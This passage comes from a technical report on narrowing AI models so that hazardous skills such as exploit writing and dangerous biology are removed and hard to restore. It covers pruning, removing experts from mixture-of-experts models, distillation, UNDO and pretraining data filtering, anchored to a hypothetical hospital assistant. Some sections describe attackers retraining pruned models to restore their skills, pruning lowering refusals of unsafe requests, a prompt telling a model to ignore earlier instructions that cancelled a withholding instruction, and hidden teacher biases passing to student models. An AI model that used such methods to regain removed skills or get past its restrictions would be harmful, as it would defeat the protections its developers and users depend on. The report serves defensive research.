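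### Pruning to remove a skill

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, used pruning as a form of unlearning. They scored each neuron by how important it was to a forget set compared with a retain set:

score = importance on forget set ÷ (importance on retain set + ε)

Importance usually meant the neuron's average activity, ignoring its sign, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron with an average activity of 0.9 on code and 0.1 on other text scores about 9, while one with 0.9 on both scores about 1. The researchers deleted the highest-scoring neurons, 2% at a time, and recalculated the scores after each round. This guards against neurons compensating for deleted ones.

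In the main experiment, researchers tried to remove programming ability from several older models while keeping general text prediction. In OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta, reducing accuracy on code by about 35% also reduced accuracy on other text by 5%. When they reduced accuracy on code by about 80%, accuracy on other text fell by 20%. Programming was therefore partly separable from general text prediction. Removing Python while keeping other programming languages was harder, as one would expect from skills that have more in common.

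The method's success may also have depended on how developers trained the model. In OPT and Galactica, pruning ordinary neurons separated code from other text much better than pruning parts of the attention layers. In Pythia, there was almost no difference. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that the cause may be dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons at each training step. Pythia's developers did not use it. The result surprised Pochinkov and Schoots because they had expected dropout to make skills harder to separate by encouraging the network to keep spare copies of each one.

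The researchers hypothesised that pruning is more likely than other methods to remove a behaviour rather than hide it. They did not test this by retraining the pruned models, because of the cost. They also left open whether the models had lost their knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text laid out like code.

### How quickly skills return

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) measured recovery directly in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*. They took four general models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights and deleted two to seven whole layers from each, choosing the layers that changed their input the least. They then retrained the models on an even mixture of six kinds of data. The table shows each model's score on two skills as a share of its original score. Function calling means writing a correctly formatted request to another program.

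| Model | Function calling, after pruning | After 1 million tokens | Mathematics, after pruning | After 1 million tokens | After 4.48 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 88% | 7% | 38% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 54% | 0% | 21% | 29% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 5% | 93% | 6% | 15% | 34% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 4% | 97% | 2% | 21% | 37% |

Retraining on a million tokens, only about a sixth of which were function-calling examples, restored most of the function-calling skill in three of the four pruned models. A tester who examined the models only before retraining would have concluded that they could not call functions. Much of the retraining ran on laptop graphics processors, so an attacker with the hospital's weights could easily afford the hardware to do the same.

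However, any pretrained model may learn function calling quickly, and Dhoka and colleagues did not compare their models with one that had never learned it. Their retraining data also closely resembled the tests, so the skills may have recovered less well on other tasks. The deleted layers were not chosen specifically to remove function calling or mathematics.

Further training does not always repair the damage from pruning. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) examined Minitron, a model made by deleting layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B. Its accuracy on a test of simple arithmetic had dropped from 58% to 13% after pruning, and nearly 100 billion tokens of further training, followed by fine-tuning, did not restore it. The missing layers may have carried out steps of the calculation that the shorter network has difficulty performing, so the lasting loss does not necessarily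 mean that pruning removed the knowledge in the sense defined earlier. A fair oracle would have the same reduced number of layers, and arithmetic might be just as hard for it to learn.

The hospital's medical assistant needs arithmetic to check a dose, but mathematics was among the first skills to collapse in all four of Dhoka and colleagues' models and the slowest to return. Pruning also cut the share of unsafe requests that the models refused from 66–97% to 29–51%. The researchers counted refusals by searching for typical phrases and did not check whether the other answers were harmful, so some of those answers may have been gibberish. But if retraining restored the assistant's fluency without restoring its refusals, its answers to unsafe requests would be more useful to an attacker.

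A firm could combine the most promising parts of this work by training a language model on medical text with group lasso, pruning it, and then trying to teach it to write exploits again. Michaud and colleagues ran this kind of retraining test only on parity networks, and neither Siam and colleagues nor Pochinkov and Schoots tried to retrain the skills outside the retained domain that their pruning had damaged. Until someone runs the test on a language model, a firm that prunes the hospital's assistant has no basis for promising the retraining-cost bound.

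## Removing experts from mixture-of-experts models

Before pruning an ordinary network, a developer has to work out which neurons to delete. A mixture-of-experts model already keeps many of its weights in separate blocks, called experts, and uses only a few experts for each token. If one expert held programming knowledge and another held medical knowledge, a firm building a model for a hospital could delete the programming expert and keep the medical one.

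### How routing works

In each layer, a small component called the router scores every expert for the current token. Only the K experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs:

y(x) = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the top K experts

Here x is the layer's internal representation of the token, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is that expert's gate value, a weighting calculated from the router's scores. If K is 2 and the router picks experts 3 and 7 with gate values of 0.7 and 0.3, the output is 0.7 × E₃(x) + 0.3 × E₇(x). The layer doesn't run the other experts for this token, but the router may pick them for the next one, so all the experts have to stay in memory.

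To delete an expert, a developer removes its weights and its row in the router. The router then selects its top K from the remaining experts, as *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) describes. Deleting an expert doesn't change the attention layers or any shared experts, which run on every token.

Developers don't assign subjects to the experts, however. They train the experts and the router together, usually with a penalty that encourages the model to use all the experts about equally. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) found that routing in a standard model grouped tokens by features such as being a preposition or a definite article. An expert that handles prepositions would be equally useful for writing exploit code and discharge letters.

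### Choosing experts with EASY-EP

Researchers first deleted experts mainly to save memory. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 method that removed experts during fine-tuning until only one was left, while preserving quality on the chosen task. In 2024, Lu and colleagues searched for the set of experts whose combined output stayed closest to the original layer's. The number of possible sets grows from 70 when keeping four of eight experts to over 10⁷⁵ when keeping 128 of 256, which is too many to test.

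DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model with 671 billion weights, has 256 experts per layer. Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, avoid the search with a method called EASY-EP. For medicine, it would work like this:

1. Collect 25 medical questions and have the full model answer them.
2. Run the questions and answers through the model once, recording which experts run on each token, their gate values and their outputs.
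3. Multiply each expert's gate value by the length of its output vector: c = g × ‖E(x)‖.
4. Measure how much the experts changed the token's representation: s = 1 − cosine similarity between the representation before and after.
5. Add up c × s over all the tokens. In each layer, keep the 128 experts with the highest totals and delete the rest.

Suppose one expert has a gate value of 0.7 and an output of length 2, while another has a gate value of 0.3 and an output of length 10. Their c values are 1.4 and 3.0, so the expert with the lower gate value contributes more. If the token's representation barely changes, with a similarity of 0.99, both values shrink to a hundredth of their size and hardly affect the totals.

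Dong and colleagues kept only 64 experts per layer in DeepSeek-R1 and tested it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The model scored 72.8% with these refinements and 2.7% when they chose experts by gate value alone.

With 128 experts and no retraining, the model performed about as well as the full model in each chosen domain. Its average over eight tests fell only from 67.2 to 66.6. The table also shows how three of the pruned models performed outside their own domains.

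| Test | Full model | Pruned for the test's own domain | Pruned for mathematics | Pruned for coding | Pruned for science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.1 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 38.0 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 63.3 | 61.1 | 46.1 | 61.1 | 53.6 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 70.9 | 70.1 | 46.9 | 39.9 | 70.1 |
| USMLE (US medical exam) | 92.7 | 91.7 | 46.4 | 41.8 | 75.9 |
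| FinanceIQ (finance) | 82.1 | 78.8 | 58.2 | 53.0 | 57.5 |
| AgentBench-OS (operating-system tasks) | 40.5 | 37.9 | 3.5 | 16.0 | 4.2 |

Removing more experts was riskier for medicine. With 64 experts, DeepSeek-R1 scored only 26.6 on the medical exam, while DeepSeek-V3, a related model not built for long reasoning, still scored 84.6. Dong and colleagues suspect that pruning damages a reasoning model's ability to write long answers even when the model retains its knowledge.

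### What the pruned models could still do

The model pruned for coding lost much of its ability outside that domain but kept some of it. It scored 39.9 on GPQA and 41.8 on the medical exam. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25, and the model kept roughly a third of its original margin over guessing. On the operating-system tasks, where guessing would score close to zero, it fell from 40.5 to 16.0. These tasks seem close to programming, so pruning for coding does not reliably preserve even related skills.

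The hospital needs to know how well a model pruned for medicine can program, but the table doesn't include that result. The closest case is the model pruned for science, which kept 85% of the full model's coding score, while the one pruned for mathematics kept 73%. If pruning for medicine has a similar effect, the hospital's assistant would still be able to program well after losing half its experts.

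Dong and colleagues also tried a blacklist, deleting experts that ranked in the top 128 for only one of three domains: mathematics, coding and science. Deleting the coding-only experts slightly raised the mathematics and science scores, but it only lowered the coding score from 63.3 to 55.7, or 88% of its original value.

Dong and colleagues suggest that the abilities survive because pruning removes some specialists but preserves "core reasoning experts" that many subjects need. A single half-sized model pruned for all the domains together still averaged 61.5, which would fit this explanation, but the reasoning could equally be in the attention layers or the shared expert, which pruning never touches. They did not delete the suspected core experts to see whether every skill failed at once.

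### REAP and rarely used experts

REAP, which Lasby and colleagues propose, also multiplies an expert's gate value by the length of its output vector. It averages the result over only the tokens on which the expert runs, whereas EASY-EP sums its scores over all tokens.

Suppose one expert runs on 500 tokens and contributes 0.1 each time, while another runs on 10 tokens and contributes 3 each time. Their summed contributions are 50 and 30, so the first expert ranks higher by sum (leaving aside EASY-EP's token weighting). REAP uses the average, so it ranks the second higher. Lasby and colleagues chose the average to keep specialised experts that seldom run. This could work against narrowing a model to medicine, because an expert that seldom runs on medical text may specialise in something else.

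Half the experts in Qwen3-Coder-480B were deleted after being scored mainly on programming and tool-use examples. The model's average on coding tests fell only from 63.6% to 61.9%, and its average on general multiple-choice tests fell from 75.0% to 69.2%. Smaller models lost more general knowledge. GLM-4.5-Air, for example, fell from 74.7% to 55.4% on the multiple-choice tests. Qwen3-Coder-480B in particular was therefore hardly narrower than before.

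When the experts were scored on general web text instead, coding ability collapsed, and some pruned models scored 0% because they could not write coherent text. Dong and colleagues saw a similar collapse in DeepSeek-R1, which scored zero on mathematics and coding after they used web text to choose which experts to keep. Deleting experts can therefore make a skill disappear from a model's outputs. Neither group retrained the models to see whether the skill would come back.

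### Specialisation within and across experts

Measurements of individual neurons help explain the mixed results. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) scored every neuron inside the experts of six models by its contribution to the output on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code, then selected the top 6.25% for each domain. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of their selected neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15–24%. Random selections would have shared about 6%.

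The models do have specialised neurons, but these don't fill whole experts. Zhou and colleagues looked at the neurons selected for only one domain and found that some experts held a disproportionate share of them. For a typical domain, these experts made up 13–23% of all experts and contained 66–83% of the domain's exclusive neurons. The router also sent these experts more of that domain's tokens. But they also contained neurons for other domains.

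If the firm deleted every expert enriched for programming, it would lose some medical neurons too, and between a sixth and a third of the programming-only neurons would remain elsewhere. The firm would also have to deal with the neurons that programming shares with other subjects, since exclusive neurons made up only 28–40% of a domain's selected neurons on average. These figures count neurons rather than measure skill, so they can't be used to predict how well the model would program afterwards. They suggest that a whole expert is too coarse a unit for separating subjects.

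Deleting individual neurons across all the experts would be more precise than removing whole experts, but it brings back the problem of skills that share neurons. Zhou and colleagues prune this way, although they aim to preserve every domain. The original GLM-4.7-Flash averaged 74.7 on 11 tasks, compared with 71.9 when they kept 75% of its neurons and 69.0 for a REAP version with 75% of its experts.

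### Experts trained to be detachable

A developer can instead plan for deletion during training. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on public web text, then made a separate expert for each of seven other collections, including news, code and mathematics. Each expert started as a copy of the public model's feed-forward layers and trained only on its own collection, while the public model's weights stayed frozen. Finally, the researchers joined all the experts to the public model with a router.

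Deleting an expert and its router row removes the weights trained on that expert's data collection. The remaining model is close to one that never trained on that collection, much closer than any method that cuts up a finished model can get.

However, the guarantee covers data, and a model can learn the same skill from more than one collection. Deleting the news expert made the model worse at writing news and had little effect on unrelated tasks. But the public model, whose training text excluded news articles, still scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full FlexOlmo. Programming is a more worrying example for the hospital. The public model scored only 1.1 on coding tests, but a version trained further on mathematics alone scored 15.8, compared with 21.0 for the version trained on code. Removing the code expert but keeping the mathematics expert might therefore leave the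 model with much of its programming ability.

FlexOlmo also requires someone to sort the training data by source. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) similarly uses data labels, rather than a learned router, to decide which modules to train. Wang and colleagues' model, EMO, avoids labels by restricting all the tokens in a document to the same limited pool of experts. Since most documents stay on one subject, the experts come to specialise in areas such as health or politics.

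Keeping only the most relevant quarter of EMO's experts lowered its scores on subject tests by about one percentage point. Doing the same to a standard model trained on the same data lowered scores by more than 10 points, and choosing the experts with EASY-EP did not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could one day switch off experts that hold risky biomedical knowledge. They report each subset's scores only on its own subject, so the results show that a medical subset could work well but not which abilities it would lack.

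### Relearning after deletion

No one seems to have published an experiment that deletes a domain's experts from an ordinary mixture-of-experts model and then retrains the rest on that domain to see how quickly the skill returns. The closest evidence is in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), where Jin, Ma and colleagues move dangerous knowledge into new experts and then delete those experts.

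REX adds eight experts to each layer of a trained model. They start as copies of the experts used more for dangerous text than for general text. In further training, dangerous text can change only the new experts and general text only the original ones, although both can change the router. REX then deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles internal activations, to reduce any dangerous knowledge that remains.

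In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, this reduced the score on WMDP's biology questions from 83.2% to 32.4%, where guessing would give 25%. Putting the new experts back raised it to 80.8%, so they held most of the knowledge. The separation was weaker in another model, Intern-S2, where deleting the new experts lowered the score only from 79.4% to 64.3%. RMU then lowered it to 29.6%, so much of the effect in that model came from RMU, which tends to suppress knowledge without removing it.

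Jin and colleagues next trained the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, leaving out the life-science material. The table gives the biology scores before and after, with RMU used alone for comparison.

| Model | REX, before | REX, after | RMU alone, before | RMU alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 32.4% | 42.8% | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Intern-S2 | 29.6% | 55.0% | 37.4% | 82.0% |
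| Gemma 4 | 33.6% | 41.3% | 29.2% | 60.8% |

REX did much better, but the comparison favours it because the researchers reattached the new experts before this training and deleted them again afterwards. Deleting them removed much of the biology that the training had revived or added. An intruder who copied the public version would train it directly and have no reason to delete anything. The result supports this procedure as a way for developers to update their own models, but it does not show how quickly someone else could restore the missing knowledge.

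The hospital could use such an arrangement if the firm kept the detached experts, did every update itself and delivered only the model without them. This would work better for removing knowledge of exploit code than of virology. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, the Qwen3.5 version scored 28.2% before the extra training and 27.3% after it, with little loss of general ability. Removing the biology knowledge lowered MMLU scores, and 57–75% of that loss came from ten biology and health subjects that make up 15% of the test.

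## Distilling a general model into a specialist

After fine-tuning, unlearning, pruning or removing experts, the hospital's model still contains some of the general model's weights, along with any skills those weights hold. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. If the student starts from random weights, it has none of the general model's weights and can learn only what the teacher's outputs contain.

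### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

The usual form of distillation comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). They pointed out that the probabilities a network gives to wrong answers are informative. An image-recognition network may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times higher than the chance of it being a carrot. A model trained only on correct answers doesn't get this information.

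A model first calculates a score zᵢ for each possible output, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising it spreads the probability more evenly. Suppose a teacher is completing the sentence "The patient took penicillin and developed a", and only three words are possible (the figures are invented):

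| Next word | Teacher's logit | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 3 | Student, T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rash | 6 | 95.0% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| fever | 3 | 4.7% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| fracture | 0 | 0.2% | 9.0% | 24.5% |

At a temperature of 1, "fever" and "fracture" are both so unlikely that the difference between them has little effect on training. At 3 it matters. The student then trains, at the same temperature, to lower the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities p and its own probabilities q:

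L = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ)

The student in the table gives "rash" the right probability but swaps the probabilities of "fever" and "fracture". If it were training only on the correct answer, "rash", its loss would be 0.41, the same as the teacher's. The distillation loss is 0.245 × log(0.245/0.090) + 0.090 × log(0.090/0.245), or about 0.155, so training continues until the student also ranks "fever" above "fracture". Distilling a language model repeats this calculation at every token, over the whole vocabulary. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

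Hinton and colleagues tried distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74.

Developers often have only the teacher's text outputs, because many companies that sell access to a model do not reveal its full probabilities. Training a student on those outputs is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but people also call it distillation. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and is trained using the teacher's probabilities for each token.

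### Where the student starts

A student can start from random weights, a copy of the teacher, or some other pretrained model. Starting from random weights helps with narrowing because developers can leave out unwanted skills without having to find them first. Drexler made a similar argument in 2015 about AI systems that might contain hidden plans. He proposed rebuilding the useful functions in new, compact structures, since "needlessly complex structures need not be understood to be discarded". He was writing about shrinking a system rather than imitating its outputs, but the same reasoning applies.

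Training a student from fresh weights can also lose traits the hospital wants. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) examined debiased teachers, which are models trained to avoid relying on misleading patterns in their data. Plain distillation did not reliably pass on the debiasing, and many students relied on such patterns more than their teachers did. Starting the student from the teacher's weights was one of three changes that helped.

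### Matching an oracle's outputs

Lee and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters for removing a skill. They trained small general models and, for each one, an oracle model whose training data excluded the unwanted material.

| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 100 million weights | 300 million weights |
| Skill to keep | English | Addition and subtraction |
| Skill to lose | Korean | Multiplication and division |
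| Relearning test | 500 steps, about 8 million tokens | 500 steps, about 2 million tokens |

The general language model was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and its oracle was trained only on the English. In the arithmetic oracle's training data, extra English text replaced the multiplication and division problems.

The researchers then trained each general model to match its oracle's outputs, on the unwanted material as well as the rest, until the KL divergence was close to zero. This match is exactly what unlearning methods that work on a model's outputs are designed to produce. They also trained a randomly initialized network of the same size to match the same oracle.

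Finally, they fine-tuned all the models on the unwanted skill. They tried ten learning rates and, at each point in training, kept the result most favourable to an attacker. The general model regained the skill quickly, although its outputs had been almost identical to the oracle's. The blank network that had learned from the same outputs took about as long as the oracle. The ratio r defined earlier would be close to 1 for the blank network and well below 1 for the general model, though Lee and colleagues plot learning curves and do not calculate r.

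This is likely because training stops changing the weights once the outputs match. If a small adjustment is enough to stop a model from predicting Korean, removing what the model learned about Korean wouldn't lower the loss further.

This is a serious problem for certifying a narrowed model by examining its outputs. One of the two students had only suppressed the skill, but even a tester who could see every probability would have struggled to tell it from the other.

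Tests with hostile prompts do not solve the problem either. The teacher in *DUET* (2026) is a general model prompted to withhold what it knows about Harry Potter. This instruction lowered its score on Harry Potter questions from 40.0 to 4.5, but a prompt telling it to ignore earlier instructions raised the score back to 37.6. A student distilled from this teacher kept a low score under the same attack, so distillation made the behaviour harder to cancel with a prompt. The result is evidence that the restriction can withstand hostile prompts, but it does not show whether it would survive retraining.

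### Unlearning before distilling

A developer who already had an oracle would use it directly, so Lee and colleagues replaced the oracle with the general model after unlearning, which a developer can make. For the unlearning, they used the three losses described earlier: gradient difference, entropy maximisation and RMU.

In 100 training steps, entropy maximisation raised the model's loss on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4, about what it would be if the model gave each of the tokenizer's roughly 256,000 tokens the same probability. The loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. The researchers then trained a blank network to match this model on the original mixture of English and Korean text, for as many steps as the original pretraining.

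The distilled models took much longer to relearn the unwanted skill than models that had only undergone unlearning, and in some cases nearly as long as the oracle. The weakest result was for RMU in arithmetic. Lee and colleagues suggest that distillation works less well when the teacher has a poor trade-off between retaining wanted skills and forgetting unwanted ones, as the RMU teacher did.

This procedure takes about as much compute as a second pretraining run. Its main advantage over filtering the original data is that unlearning needed labels for less than 0.01% of that data, while filtering requires a decision about all of it.

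Even a perfect result would only make the student relearn as slowly as an oracle. If the assistant can program, that may still be faster than the hospital's contract allows.

### UNDO

To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. Instead of starting with a blank network, it damages a copy of the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The student's starting weights are

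θ_student = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

where N is a set of random weights of the kind used to start a new network, α sets how much of the old model to replace, and β sets the strength of the noise. If a weight is 0.50, the random value is 0.20, α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212. Most of the damage in this example comes from shrinking the old weight. The researchers found that α mattered much more than β, and that shrinking with no noise at all could also work. With both set to 1, the student is a blank network.

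The unlearned model then acts as the teacher. Distillation continues until the student reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the skills to keep, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once. The researchers scored robustness as

(P_UNDO − P_unlearned) ÷ (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

where each P is a model's performance on the unwanted skill after the relearning test. A score of 0 means UNDO was no better than unlearning alone, and 1 means it was as good as retraining on perfectly filtered data.

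More damage made the models more robust but took longer to repair. In the language experiment, the trade-off was roughly linear, and an α of 0.2 helped noticeably. In arithmetic, α had to be at least 0.55 to make a meaningful difference. At its strongest, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on filtered data with 60–80% of the compute. But Lee and colleagues count compute in training steps, and each distillation step also has to run the teacher, which typically adds about a third to the compute per step. The real saving is therefore probably smaller.

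UNDO also resisted relearning better than three other methods, two of them designed for that purpose. Those methods often performed well at first, but the unwanted skill had largely returned after 500 steps of fine-tuning.

### A weaker result on a real model

The models in these experiments were tiny, and Korean is easier to separate from English than virology is from medicine. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google, using the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge described earlier. They attacked the resulting models with seven kinds of retraining, which differed in the mixture of texts, their format and length, and whether the attacker slightly altered the weights first.

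UNDO slowed relearning in every case, but it also lowered the score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, by 4.88% on average. Other methods balanced resisting relearning and keeping general ability about as well, so UNDO no longer had the clear advantage it had shown in the small models.

Lee and colleagues think they distilled Gemma too little. They had to use an α of only 0.25 because the model did not recover from the damage from higher values. Its MMLU score fell from 55% to 49% after distillation with an α of 0.25, to 37% with 0.35, and to 25%, the level of guessing, with 0.6. In the small models, repairing the damage from an α of 0.6 had taken about 35% of the pretraining text for language and 20% for arithmetic. For Gemma, they used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the two trillion in its pretraining.

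This explanation is plausible but untested. If Gemma needed the same shares as the small models, UNDO would take 400 to 700 billion tokens. The researchers' runs took about seven hours on one high-end graphics processor, so at the same speed the full job would take four to seven days on a hundred such processors. A specialised firm could afford that for a model this small. Getting suitable text may be harder, because Google has not published Gemma's pretraining data, and Lee and colleagues suspect that their substitute covered a narrower range of material.

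### What crosses uninvited

A student model that starts untrained learns only from the teacher's outputs, but those outputs can contain more than the developer intended. When Hinton and colleagues removed every picture of a 3 from the student's training data, the student still recognised 87% of the 3s in the test. Most of its mistakes came from a single number in the network, the bias for the answer "3", which was too low. When the researchers raised it, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s.

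The information came from the teacher's probabilities for other digits. The teacher might assign a 2 with a certain curve a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3, and another 2 a one-in-a-billion chance. A high temperature amplified these differences, and the student could learn what a 3 looks like from enough of them.

A student model trained for medical work would face a milder version of this problem. In the digit task, "3" was one of only ten possible answers, so the teacher gave it a probability for every picture. A working exploit is a long sequence of tokens, and the teacher's probabilities for the next word of a discharge letter probably contain very little information about how to write an exploit. Even so, the absence of a skill from the training text does not prove that the student lacks it.

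Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a stranger kind of leak, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They filter out any reply that contains anything except numbers. A student model trained on the remaining lists sometimes becomes much more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

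The original explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. When they do, under certain conditions, a training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's also moves its weights in the teacher's direction, whatever the outputs are about. The same weights produce both the numbers and the preference, so training the student to match the numbers also changes its preference. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different random weights, which suggested that a student with newly initialized weights would be safe.

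Later work has weakened that reassurance. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what the teacher and student had in common, using small Pythia and OLMo models. For each arrangement, they counted how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The control students had trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The last column gives the median rise in the probability of naming that animal among the students counted.

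| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

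Sharing initial weights made transfer much stronger in Pythia, but transfer could happen without it. When the student trained on the teacher's full probabilities instead of the numbers it generated, teacher-student pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In these experiments, a few hundred distinct text samples, used repeatedly, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000.

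The evidence still conflicts on how common this is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that three animal preferences did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile even within one model. In their Qwen experiments, a preference for wolves rose from 9% to 50% with one size of low-rank adapter, but reached only 13% when they removed the model's standard opening instruction from the test. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they call it an artifact of adapters. That description is too strong, because Tang and colleagues did get transfer while training all the weights of a small Pythia model. However, some of Tang and colleagues' largest effects between different Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the students' language ability.

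These studies all concern preferences and similar traits, which are much simpler than the skill of writing an exploit. The relearning tests by Lee and colleagues provide better evidence about skills. If much hidden Korean had passed from the teachers to the fresh students, those students would have relearned Korean faster than the oracle, but the best of them did not. UNDO is less reassuring because its student keeps part of the teacher's weights.

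For the hospital, the more realistic danger is a teacher model with a bias, such as favouring one company's drugs. The firm could delete every mention of that company from the training text and still pass the bias on to the student. The risk may also grow with the amount of training text, and a specialist needs a lot of it. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), the measured strength of a teacher's hidden trait in the student rose from 2.0 to 8.5 as the number of training examples grew from 10,000 to 60,000. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a method for finding and blocking such a trait without knowing in advance what it is, but its experiments cover only one model. A firm would do better to choose its teacher carefully and test the student for the teacher's known faults.

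### Choosing the distillation text

The distillation loss is an average over whatever texts the developer chooses:

L = E[d(teacher's output on x, student's output on x)], with x from the chosen texts

Here d measures the difference between the two outputs. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) warns that a student can match its teacher on the main score but lose other abilities the user needs. When the goal is narrowing, it is just as easy to wrongly assume that the student lacks other abilities, since a good medical score doesn't show whether it has them.

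The simplest choice is to distil a general teacher into an untrained student using medical text alone. The teacher could generate as many practice notes and letters as the firm was willing to pay for. These would help with the shortage of real clinical notes, though they would reflect what the teacher had learned about clinical notes. The loss would not directly limit what the student did on other text. In an extreme case, Hinton and colleagues found that a student trained only on pictures of 7s and 8s had learned to recognise most other digits too. It got 47.3% of a test of all ten digits wrong, but only 13.2% after they lowered its biases for 7 and 8.

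Lee and colleagues instead included Korean in their distillation text. Their teacher had already unlearned Korean, so the student was explicitly trained to produce near-random output for it. They did not try the same teacher with English text alone, so it is unclear how much the Korean text contributed. Their method also needs a list of skills to remove. A firm could avoid this by using a model narrowed by Exclusive Unlearning as the teacher, since that model already gives near-random output on much of what lies outside medicine. A blank student might then resist the 400 everyday examples that undid much of Exclusive Unlearning's protection. It would probably also copy the teacher's uneven boundary, including whatever knowledge of dangerous biology the medical training had preserved. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.

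In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, which gives the developer less direct control over it and may limit what the student can learn. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) bases its conclusion on experiments with different teachers that had been given new facts, a new reasoning skill, or both. If that conclusion holds more widely, on-policy distillation would be a poor way to teach an assistant new drug facts, but it might pass on fewer dangerous facts.

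Whatever text the firm used, it would have to test the student on abilities outside medicine. *ReAD* (2026) describes a suitable experiment in which researchers distil a student towards one ability at a time, using several amounts of text, and then score it on all the others. In the hospital's case, the results for medicine would show how much programming ability the student also gained.

In practice, the firm would probably reuse pretrained weights instead of starting with a blank network, because the pruning experiments showed that this takes much less data. The cheapest plan would be to download a small open-weight model and train it on medical answers written by a larger one. The hospital might get a good assistant, but the small model would keep everything it learned in its own pretraining, possibly including how to write exploits. The slow relearning that Lee and colleagues measured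 in their blank students would therefore not indicate how such a model would behave.

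## Keeping capabilities out during pretraining

Unlearning, pruning and distillation all begin with a model that already has the unwanted skill. A developer who pretrains a model can instead try to avoid teaching it that skill. The developer then releases the oracle model, which earlier experiments used only for comparison, as the product. If the hospital's assistant came from a model never trained on exploit code, the ratio r would be 1 by definition.

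In practice nobody builds a perfect oracle. Researchers who want a model without Korean can leave out the Korean text, but virology and exploit code are scattered, unlabelled, across a vast number of web pages.

### Filtering whole documents

A document filter scores each document for how likely it is to contain unwanted material, and the developer discards everything above a threshold. Recall is the share of unwanted documents that the filter catches. Precision is the share of discarded documents that were unwanted. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision.

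The largest public test of filtering comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted open-weight models that knew little about biological threats, and they built a filter with two stages:

1. A list of suspicious terms, which a language model extracted from 24,453 documents in the biology forget set of WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data. More than 90% of documents pass at this stage, which needs only a simple text search.
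2. A small classifier, which reads the remaining documents and decides which ones to discard. The researchers trained it on about 198,000 labelled examples.

Running the classifier took about 0.8% of the computation needed to train a model. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) put the classifier's precision at only 44% when its recall was 98%. If 10,000 documents in a million were unwanted, a filter with those figures would catch 9,800 of them and also discard about 12,500 harmless ones.

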